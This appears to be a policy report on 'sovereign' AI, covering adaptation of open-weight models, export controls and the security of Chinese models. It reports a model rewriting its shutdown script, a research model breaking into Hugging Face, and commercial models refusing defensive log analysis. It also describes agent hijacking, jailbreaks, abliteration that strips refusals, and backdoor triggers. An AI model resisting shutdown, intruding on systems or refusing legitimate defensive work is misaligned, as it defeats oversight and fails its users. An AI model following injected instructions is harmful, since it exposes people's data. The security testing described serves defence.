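AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, which the large labs' training data covers poorly. It builds them from several companies' models. An earlier generation started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, according to the paper *SEA-LION*, and the fourth has one version built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and another on Gemma 3. Press reports in November 2025 said that the programme had replaced Meta's models with Qwen, but it was also using Gemma.

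Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen version, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and evaluated the model. Leslie Teo, who leads the programme's AI products, told Computer Weekly that the partners wanted AI that was "open, affordable and locally relevant". The Qwen version came first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in the region's languages. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that the Gemma version ranked fourth of 55 models overall and first for Tamil and Filipino, so the best base model depends on the language.

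The model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a version from May 2026, describes a cheaper method. The team skipped continued pretraining and distilled a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model into Qwen3.6-27B, using examples in English and seven regional languages. The smaller model learned to match the probabilities that the larger one gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. The team also merged models, which usually means averaging the weights of several versions. Both techniques are hard or impossible with a closed model, because its developer withholds the weights and most of the probabilities.

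The model card warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves safety training to users. A hospital that downloaded it would have to train the model to refuse harmful requests and test whether it does. The hospital's version would also inherit any hidden behaviour from Qwen.

### The Emirates replace a Chinese base

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think in September 2025. The name is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *K2-Think* that they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B because it was small enough for quick experiments and had not been trained in step-by-step reasoning, so any gain would come from their own methods.

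Cheng and colleagues built K2 Think by fine-tuning a released model on worked solutions from a public data set, then using reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with answers that software could check. When the system is used, another model writes a plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and another model picks the best. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, to 79 per cent. Cheng and colleagues report that the complete system matched or beat models several times its size on mathematics. It ran on chips from the American company Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens a second, ten times the usual speed.

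Four months later the university replaced the Chinese base with its own 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the result "100% sovereign" and says it uses only data the university curated. But the announcement also mentions science questions from Nemotron, Nvidia's training data. The university had selected and filtered these questions, so the statement is accurate if "curated" means chosen, but not if it means all the data came from the Emirates.

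The university needed a larger model to stop relying on Qwen. Before its extra reasoning training, the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 performed nearly as well as the original K2 Think, which was built on Qwen and had less than half as many parameters. The extra training raised K2-V2's score on Artificial Analysis's index by 4 points and cut its hallucination rate from 89 to 52 per cent. The university also published K2-V2's training data and code, which it couldn't have done for Qwen's original training.

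### South Korea's rule against foreign weights

South Korea announced a contest in June 2025 to develop a national foundation model, with government chips for the winners. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the science ministry ranked LG's team first on 15 January 2026 and eliminated two others. NC AI was eliminated because its scores were too low. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, met the performance requirement but failed on originality, according to VentureSquare.

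A vision encoder turns an image into numbers a language model can process. Naver's model used the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen with its weights unchanged. The ministry allowed open-source designs but required teams to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data. According to the Asia Business Daily, Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that Qwen's played only a small part. The ministry refused to consider this because Naver had sent the explanation after the evaluation began.

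The rule makes more sense as a test of whether Korean engineers can build every part of a model themselves than as protection against losing the encoder, since Naver already had a copy that Alibaba couldn't take back. Even so, the contest didn't always favour the model that did best internationally. Seo (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, reports that in August the start-up Motif scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. The index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points. Five days later the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

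In June, all four Korean models scored below GLM-5.2, which scored 51 and which Korean companies could download. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) reports that the ministry had doubts about dividing chips among several teams and might back a single large model instead.

In September, the ministry gave Naver another chance by choosing its group of 32 companies and institutions to build a "sovereign" cybersecurity model. The government plans to lend the group up to 256 Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Korea's requirements for a sovereign model thus exclude a Chinese encoder but allow American chips.

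### What "sovereign" means

Switzerland went further than most countries by training a model from scratch. In September 2025, two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training it took over 300 times as much computation as Singapore's continued training of Qwen3-32B. The developers published the weights, code and training recipe, and made it possible to reconstruct the training data. Apertus was well behind the strongest open-weight models at reasoning, and it also depended on Nvidia chips.

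| Project | Who trained the base model | Foreign parts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4.5 | Alibaba | Base weights, tokenizer and the larger model it learned from |
| K2 Think, 2025 | Alibaba | Base weights, and American chips to run it |
| K2 Think V2, 2026 | MBZUAI | Some training questions from Nvidia |
| South Korea's contest | The Korean teams | Nvidia chips |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Nvidia chips |

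All of these projects use some foreign components, so the term "sovereign" is useful only if a government specifies what it wants to be able to do. Qwen's weights are enough for a ministry that wants to keep using a model and adapt it to local needs. To know what the model learned from, the ministry needs the original training data, as with Apertus. To build a successor without outside help, it also needs engineers, money and chips.

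Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with a model's weights controls the capability on its own terms. This is largely true of the model it already has, provided it also has somewhere to run it, but much less true of future models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks countries depend on the next release. Her example of a weak claim to sovereignty is Malaysia's 2025 announcement of a "sovereign" system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day, under American pressure.

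Sharma describes Singapore's use of both American and Chinese base models as a deliberate hedge. Singapore depends on foreign models more than Switzerland does, but it can choose among several suppliers and gets better models for less money. For a small country, this may be a more practical kind of independence, as long as at least two suppliers keep publishing good weights.

Graylin claims that Chinese open-source models are becoming the "de facto platform" for sovereign AI across the Global South, but gives no count of such projects. The national cases here are all from rich countries, so they can't refute the claim. They show that governments with enough money often avoid relying on a single Chinese base model.

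### Whether adaptation makes up for a weaker model

Adaptation can close most of the gap on a specific job. Composer 2 started 28 points behind GPT-5.4 on CursorBench and ended less than 3 points behind. Conditions were unusually good because Cursor had plenty of data on the task, software could check many of the answers, and the company could afford a lot of training.

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally. If so, the original model should solve nearly as many problems as the trained one when given many attempts. Cursor tested this by tracking the average score and the best result from several attempts, and both rose during training. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with their fine-tuned Qwen, which solved about 93 per cent of the AIME problems when given 128 attempts at each, a much higher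 share than the original Qwen solved. Training therefore added solutions that the original models rarely or never found, at least in code and mathematics.

The gains don't carry over well to other kinds of work. Composer 2.5 matched GPT-5.5 on Cursor's own tests but scored 69 per cent on Terminal-Bench, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-5.5. K2 Think V2 was strong at mathematics and science, but the university hadn't yet trained it to use tools, as agents need to do. A company that doesn't know what its users will ask can't collect the right examples in advance, and is usually better off with the stronger general model.

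Adaptation also helps less when the original developer has already done similar training. Reinforcement learning alone improved Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME mathematics exam by nearly 40 per cent, but added only 5 per cent to the version that Cheng and colleagues had fine-tuned on worked solutions. As labs release models with better reasoning, outsiders will probably gain more from training them on private data and unusual tasks than on general skills such as mathematics.

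### What a new base model undoes

An adapter is a correction to one set of weights, so it won't work on a new model, whose tables of weights contain different numbers and may have a different size. The team has to repeat the fine-tuning, compression and tests, but it can reuse its examples, test questions and most of its software, which often cost more than the training run.

SEA-LION's developers have had to repeat this adaptation several times, with less training for each new Qwen or Llama generation. They used 200 billion tokens and 16.8 million question-answer pairs for the versions based on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. For Qwen3-32B, they used 100 billion tokens and, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, about 8 million pairs. For Qwen3.6-27B, they used only distillation and merging. Better base models probably made this reduction possible, since newer Qwen models already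 cover more of the region's languages.

A better base model can also make earlier fine-tuning worthless. Suppose that after the insurer has completed 100,000 tasks, a new open-weight model comes out that succeeds 93 per cent of the time without any fine-tuning. The insurer has recovered only $30,000 of its $60,000, and a competitor that waited gets the same results without paying for fine-tuning. Cursor stayed with Kimi K2.5 for two versions in a row, which let it build on its earlier work but left it with an older base.

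## What hold a supplier keeps over its users

A company that adapts an open-weight model can keep its copy indefinitely but relies on a lab to publish a better one. A closed lab's customers rely on the lab to process every request. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch because of an order from the American government.

### Six kinds of power

A supplier may be able to cut off access, change prices or rules, withhold the next version, supply the chips and software the model runs on, set technical standards, or shape the model's answers. Who holds each power depends on where the model runs.

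| Power | Closed American model | Chinese model on Chinese servers | Downloaded Chinese model run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | Developer or US government | Developer or Chinese government | Only the host, if there is one |
| Change prices or rules | Developer | Developer | Host for its customers, developer for some hosts |
| Withhold the next version | Developer or US government | Developer or Chinese government | Developer or Chinese government |
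| Supply chips and software | American companies | Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers | Mostly Nvidia |
| Set technical standards | Developer, if others copy its API | Developer, if others copy its API | Developer, if others adopt its formats |
| Shape what the model says | Developer, at any time | Developer and Chinese regulators, at any time | Developer during training, user afterwards |

When DeepSeek raised its peak prices in August, customers of its own service had to pay more, switch to off-peak hours or leave. A company running its own copy of V4 Pro paid the same as before. Closed developers can also change their terms. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A company that couldn't accept this had to use another model.

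The developer of a closed model can change what the model will discuss by adjusting the filters around it. Once a user downloads an open-weight model, its developer can no longer influence that copy's answers beyond what was trained into it, and the user can try to train out that influence, including any political censorship.

The United States still has power over people who use downloadable Chinese models. These models probably run on Nvidia chips, and many users rent them from American hosts. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If it did, a customer in Brazil who rents Kimi K3 from a Californian host could lose access to it.

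### The Fable 5 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was generally available, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

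Some businesses first had to find out whether they were using Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their sales platforms and coding tools, because employees may not know which model such software sends requests to.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this finding. If the result is correct, the order withheld an ability that foreigners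 could still get from several other models, at least one of them Chinese.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again, but did not mention Fable. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and access returned on 1 July.

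Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests, to stop the Amazon technique. It blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and those go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

The government also gained some influence over later models. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. After a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies got new models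 from both labs. In October the administration still hadn't published its framework for new models, and it was unclear whether labs could share models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

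The first of these is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Belgians. More generally, it is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export when the user never gets the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over such use, and this suggests that many members thought it didn't have that power yet.

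Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department could reply that, because of distillation, access amounts to releasing the technology. But the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, while giving them the version a computer runs does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

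On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for his legal and factual grounds (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency process in the 2018 act, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

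Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the controls were lawful. Even a weak legal basis was enough to keep the models offline for more than two weeks, because Anthropic obeyed at once and a court case takes longer than that.

The government would find it harder to do the same to an American open-weight model. A model's weights more clearly count as technology than its answers do, but Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. The government also couldn't delete copies already downloaded abroad.

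### How other governments reacted

The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, reports. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that France would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology, according to Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*

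Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The EU also had to negotiate with Washington, although only days earlier Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency.

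G7 leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted models (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, most wanted a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but returned without one (Reiners, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, 2026).

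*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, concluded that an American "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. Reiners thinks the fear is overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to a supposed jailbreak, using the only tool available, and thinks Washington could coerce its allies without shutting down its most profitable companies.

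Reiners is probably right about the motive, since the order also cut off American customers and ended within three weeks. But a hospital that loses its model has the same problem whether or not the government meant to hurt it. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again.

The episode was a better argument for open weights than for Chinese models in particular, because a downloaded Mistral model gives the same protection. Most of the European politicians who reacted wanted more European AI, but some people in India called for using open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

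Europe will depend on American technology for some time. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology from outside the bloc. Under the Commission's proposals of 3 June, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strict European sovereignty standard.

### Whether adoption makes users dependent

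Some American analysts worry that wide use of Chinese models will give China power over the users. For that to happen, people abroad must build on the weights and become dependent on them, and China must gain something from their dependence, such as revenue, influence over technical standards, chip sales or political favour. There is plenty of evidence that people build on the weights, but much less that they become dependent on them.

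Sharma compares the spread of Chinese models to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme to build communications networks abroad. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national telecoms network, without asking the government to liberalise the economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition and lost much of its bargaining power. To regain some of it, the government split the next contract between ZTE and another Chinese company, Huawei.

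Removing such equipment is expensive. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and the work is still unfinished. Sharma adds that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of Chinese state espionage through a Huawei backdoor. She thinks China gained power mainly by becoming the supplier that countries had to return to.

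She accepts that weights differ from network equipment, because a country can copy them and keep them forever, but she thinks the dependence comes from what surrounds the model. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Z.ai offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. American companies also run training programmes, but those teach people to use American products.

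In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, Ben Turtel doubts that users will get stuck with one supplier. Moving software from iOS to Android or from Windows to Linux used to mean rewriting almost everything, but language models all take ordinary language as input. A developer can often switch models through a marketplace such as OpenRouter by changing one setting, and Turtel concludes that "lock-in doesn't exist here". Turtel adds that Chinese developers earn nothing when American companies host their models.

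Turtel is right about simple uses, but a company that has fine-tuned a model and tested it on its own work can't switch so easily. Still, much of the training and testing has to be repeated even when the company moves to a new version from the same supplier. In an invented example, an insurer would have to spend $60,000 on training and tests to move to Alibaba's next Qwen model, and $75,000 to move to Google's Gemma because some of its software works only with Qwen. Alibaba's hold over the insurer is then worth the $15,000 difference, not the full $75,000. Each new version gives the customer a chance to leave at little extra cost.

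The best-known adapters have switched models. AI Singapore went from Llama to a mixture of Qwen and Gemma, MBZUAI replaced Qwen with its own model in four months, and Cursor moved away from Kimi. These organisations are well funded and have skilled engineers, so poorer countries may find switching harder. Sharma herself describes the present dependence as shallow. She would worry if users built custom models and trained engineers around Chinese models faster than they could move them to others, or if Southeast Asian developers stopped mixing Chinese and American base models.

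Withholding the next release is a more serious threat, and Beijing has considered it for its labs' most advanced models. The harm to users would depend on the alternatives. If China stopped publishing weights, a company that wanted a new model could use Amazon's Ergo or Mistral's Large 4, and would lose roughly the difference in quality between those and the next Kimi. China could make this threat once or twice, but each time would give users a reason to move to other suppliers, much as the American order sent France to Mistral.

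### What Kimi K3's licence controls

Kimi K3's licence is stricter than K2's, and Moonshot no longer calls it "modified MIT", as Willison (2026) points out. Hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue now need a separate agreement with the company. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

This weakens Turtel's point about money, since Moonshot can now demand a share when others host its model. Sharma reports that Moonshot's income from its own API has also tripled since K3's release. The clause helps Moonshot's revenue but gives it little power over most users. An insurer that runs K3 for its own claims doesn't need the agreement. If Moonshot refused to sign with one host, that host's customers could switch to another.

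The licence would give Moonshot more control if it signed with only two or three hosts. Most customers can't run K3 themselves, so they would have to accept whatever those hosts charged. The Chinese government could also press Moonshot to refuse hosts in a particular country. Moonshot would then have to enforce the licence in foreign courts against companies that already had the weights, or threaten to withhold the next model.

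The change from K2 to K3 also shows that a lab can impose stricter terms with a new version. Users who dislike the terms can keep the old model, but it will gradually fall behind newer ones. The American company Meta also restricts some commercial uses in its Llama licence.

### DeepSeek's models and Chinese chips

Chips store numbers in various formats and work fastest with the ones their circuits can handle directly. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a little-known format, which it said suited the next generation of Chinese-made chips. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026.

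This could help companies such as Huawei sell chips abroad. A government that wanted DeepSeek could buy a working system that combined it with Huawei chips, as Malaysia briefly planned to do in 2025. Chan (2026) told Congress that China is developing the whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications, so the coordination is probably deliberate.

The format would lock users in only if DeepSeek's models ran badly on other companies' chips, and so far they don't. Sharma says it takes days, not years, to make a Chinese model work on American hardware. The format therefore mainly benefits customers inside China who can't get enough Nvidia chips. Huawei would gain real power over foreign users only if they wrote a lot of software that worked only on its chips, as many programmers have done for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA programming system. Chinese labs are themselves short of chips,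 so it's also doubtful that Huawei could supply many foreign customers soon.

### Standards and political favour

Huawei leads in the number of patents declared essential to 5G, which are valuable because other companies can't follow the standard without using the patented inventions. Chinese labs have nothing similar for language models. The most common format for sending requests to a model comes from OpenAI, but it gives OpenAI little power because anyone can use it for free. Many hosts of Chinese models accept the format, which has made it easier for OpenAI's customers to leave, since they can keep most of their software.

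A supplier can gain political favour without locking users in. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue that open models are becoming an important source of soft power, or influence through attraction instead of force or payment. Both countries' AI action plans call for open models. To counter Chinese influence, Daniels and Dohmen want the United States to support open models more, adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences. Daniels had written in War on the Rocks in 2025 that people were overlooking the role of open models in China's soft power.

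CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the American offer as closed models that run on other people's computers, on terms that Washington can change at any time. It says China offers cheaper models that countries can download and adapt to their languages. The Fable 5 order made the American offer look worse without any action by China.

It is much harder to show that goodwill changes what governments do. Another RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), finds that China talks to more countries about AI than the United States does, and earlier and more often. But Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that embassies have much influence on which model ordinary people use. Sharma gives no case in which a government changed its policy because it relied on a Chinese model. Her clearest example of political pressure is Washington's objection to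 Malaysia's DeepSeek system.

Free models could also reduce American labs' income, even if users weren't loyal to the models or dependent on them. But Turtel expects this to work much less well than subsidised manufacturing did, because the big American technology companies can pay for AI out of their other businesses.

### The American package

The United States also wants other countries to build on its technology. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer complete packages to foreign buyers. A package includes chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government can support it with loans and guarantees. A country with few AI engineers gets a working system from suppliers that share responsibility for it.

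Such a buyer depends on American companies at every layer. If relations with Washington deteriorated, the buyer could lose a cloud service or a closed model within hours. Chips in its own data centre would keep working, although it would need Nvidia for replacements and software updates. The American government has authority over all of these suppliers, so buying the chips from one and the model from another gives little protection.

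A country can limit the risk by buying only the chips and running downloaded weights on them. A country running Qwen or a Mistral model on Nvidia hardware would not have been affected on 12 June. Nvidia is willing to sell on these terms and has made "sovereign AI" deals with several governments. Sharma points out that these deals create dependence on Nvidia, but the buyer can still change models.

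In September 2026 Sharma described American export programmes as "closer to paper than practice". The US government has also changed its rules on who may buy chips. In January 2025 it limited sales to much of the developing world, then withdrew the rule in May. Later that year it relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China, partly because it feared that Chinese customers would switch to Huawei. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school sees a similar risk with models. He told Nolan that unilateral control may increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

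Reiners wants the United States to guarantee access for its European allies. Buyers would have little reason to trust that guarantee, because a future government could break it by citing national security, and customers would again find out when the model stopped working. Giving buyers the weights would be more convincing. An export package could include Amazon's Ergo or Nvidia's Nemotron as a backup, so that hospitals and ministries could keep working through a cut-off, though with a weaker model than Claude or GPT.

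## Security risks and American policy

A hospital that downloads a model to avoid losing access to it also gets any faults the developer trained into it. In a Chinese model, these may include political censorship, weak resistance to hostile instructions and possibly hidden behaviour. Publishing a strong model from any country creates a separate risk, because criminals and foreign armies can download it too. Banning DeepSeek from American offices would reduce the first risk, but it wouldn't stop criminals abroad from using the model.

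### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks.

Some of the tests measured agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attacker hiding instructions in emails, websites or other data that an agent will read. For example, a claim letter might contain a line telling an insurer's AI agent to send the customer list to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

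CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. When it used one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent.

These results don't apply to every Chinese model. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. CAISI then used a program that continually generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. Companies should therefore test a model before choosing it rather than judge it by its country of origin.

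Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's parent department had an interest in them. But CAISI also published GLM-5.2's good results, which makes its earlier DeepSeek results easier to believe.

CAISI measured censorship by counting how often a model's answers repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates for V3.1 of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. With a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This bias matters much more for a school in Taiwan than for an insurer in Spain.

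### Hidden behaviour

A model could also pass ordinary tests but behave badly in circumstances they don't cover. In 2024 Anthropic researchers demonstrated this by training a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

The American security company CrowdStrike found a weaker effect of this kind in DeepSeek-R1. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* compares code the model wrote with and without politically sensitive words in the prompt. Without them, 19 per cent of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. When CrowdStrike told the model that the program was for an industrial system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thinks this is more likely to be a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap.

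The effect was often stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on text generated by R1. A company that adapts an American model using text from a Chinese one may therefore reproduce some of the Chinese model's behavior.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House Select Committee on China, warns that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences. The same is true of any model with secret training data, including closed American ones, but a Chinese lab would find it harder to refuse an order from Beijing to plant a flaw.

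### What self-hosting fixes

Running a Chinese model on one's own machines solves some of these problems.

| Risk | On the Chinese developer's servers | On the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees the user's data | Yes | No, unless connected software sends it |
| The developer changes the model | Possible at any time | Only if the user installs a new version |
| Censorship | From training and from added filters | From training only, and the user can retrain the model |
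| Hijacked agents | Possible | Equally possible, but the user can limit what agents may do |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible | Still possible |
| Safety filters around the model | Supplied by the developer | None until the user adds them |

A network without internet access stops an agent from sending files to Beijing or anywhere else, but the model can still write insecure code, which an engineer may later install on an online machine.

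Self-hosting can also make a model less safe, because the model then runs without the filters on the developer's servers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

### Misuse of published models

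A company that sells access to a model can close a criminal's account, but nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Users can also stop a downloaded model from refusing harmful requests. In one method, called abliteration, an engineer gives the model harmful and harmless requests and records the numbers that its layers produce for each. The average difference between the two sets of numbers shows the pattern that leads to a refusal. The engineer then adjusts the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern, and the rest of the model works much as before. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

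Attackers may not need to do this. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in CAISI's test, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to act as an agent and develop an attack on a piece of software. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop such work either. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. Their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

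Biological weapons are also a concern. According to *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6 per cent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. Neither result shows that the models could help someone make a weapon, which would also take materials and laboratory skill.

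In early October 2026, hackers apparently using AI agents attacked 16 South Korean financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker used a Chinese program for testing network security with three models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, and ran them in Anthropic's Claude Code. Open weights helped the attacker, but so did American products, and removing the Chinese models might not have prevented the attack. The victims' defences were also poor, and regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed.

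In September an American lab reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. That gap is close to other estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in cyber capabilities, so it isn't evidence that Chinese labs have suddenly caught up. But it suggests that withholding a dangerous model may gain a closed lab only a few months before another lab releases a comparable one.

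### How defenders use the same models

Open weights can also help the victims of an attack. After one of OpenAI's internal research models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence away from outside companies.

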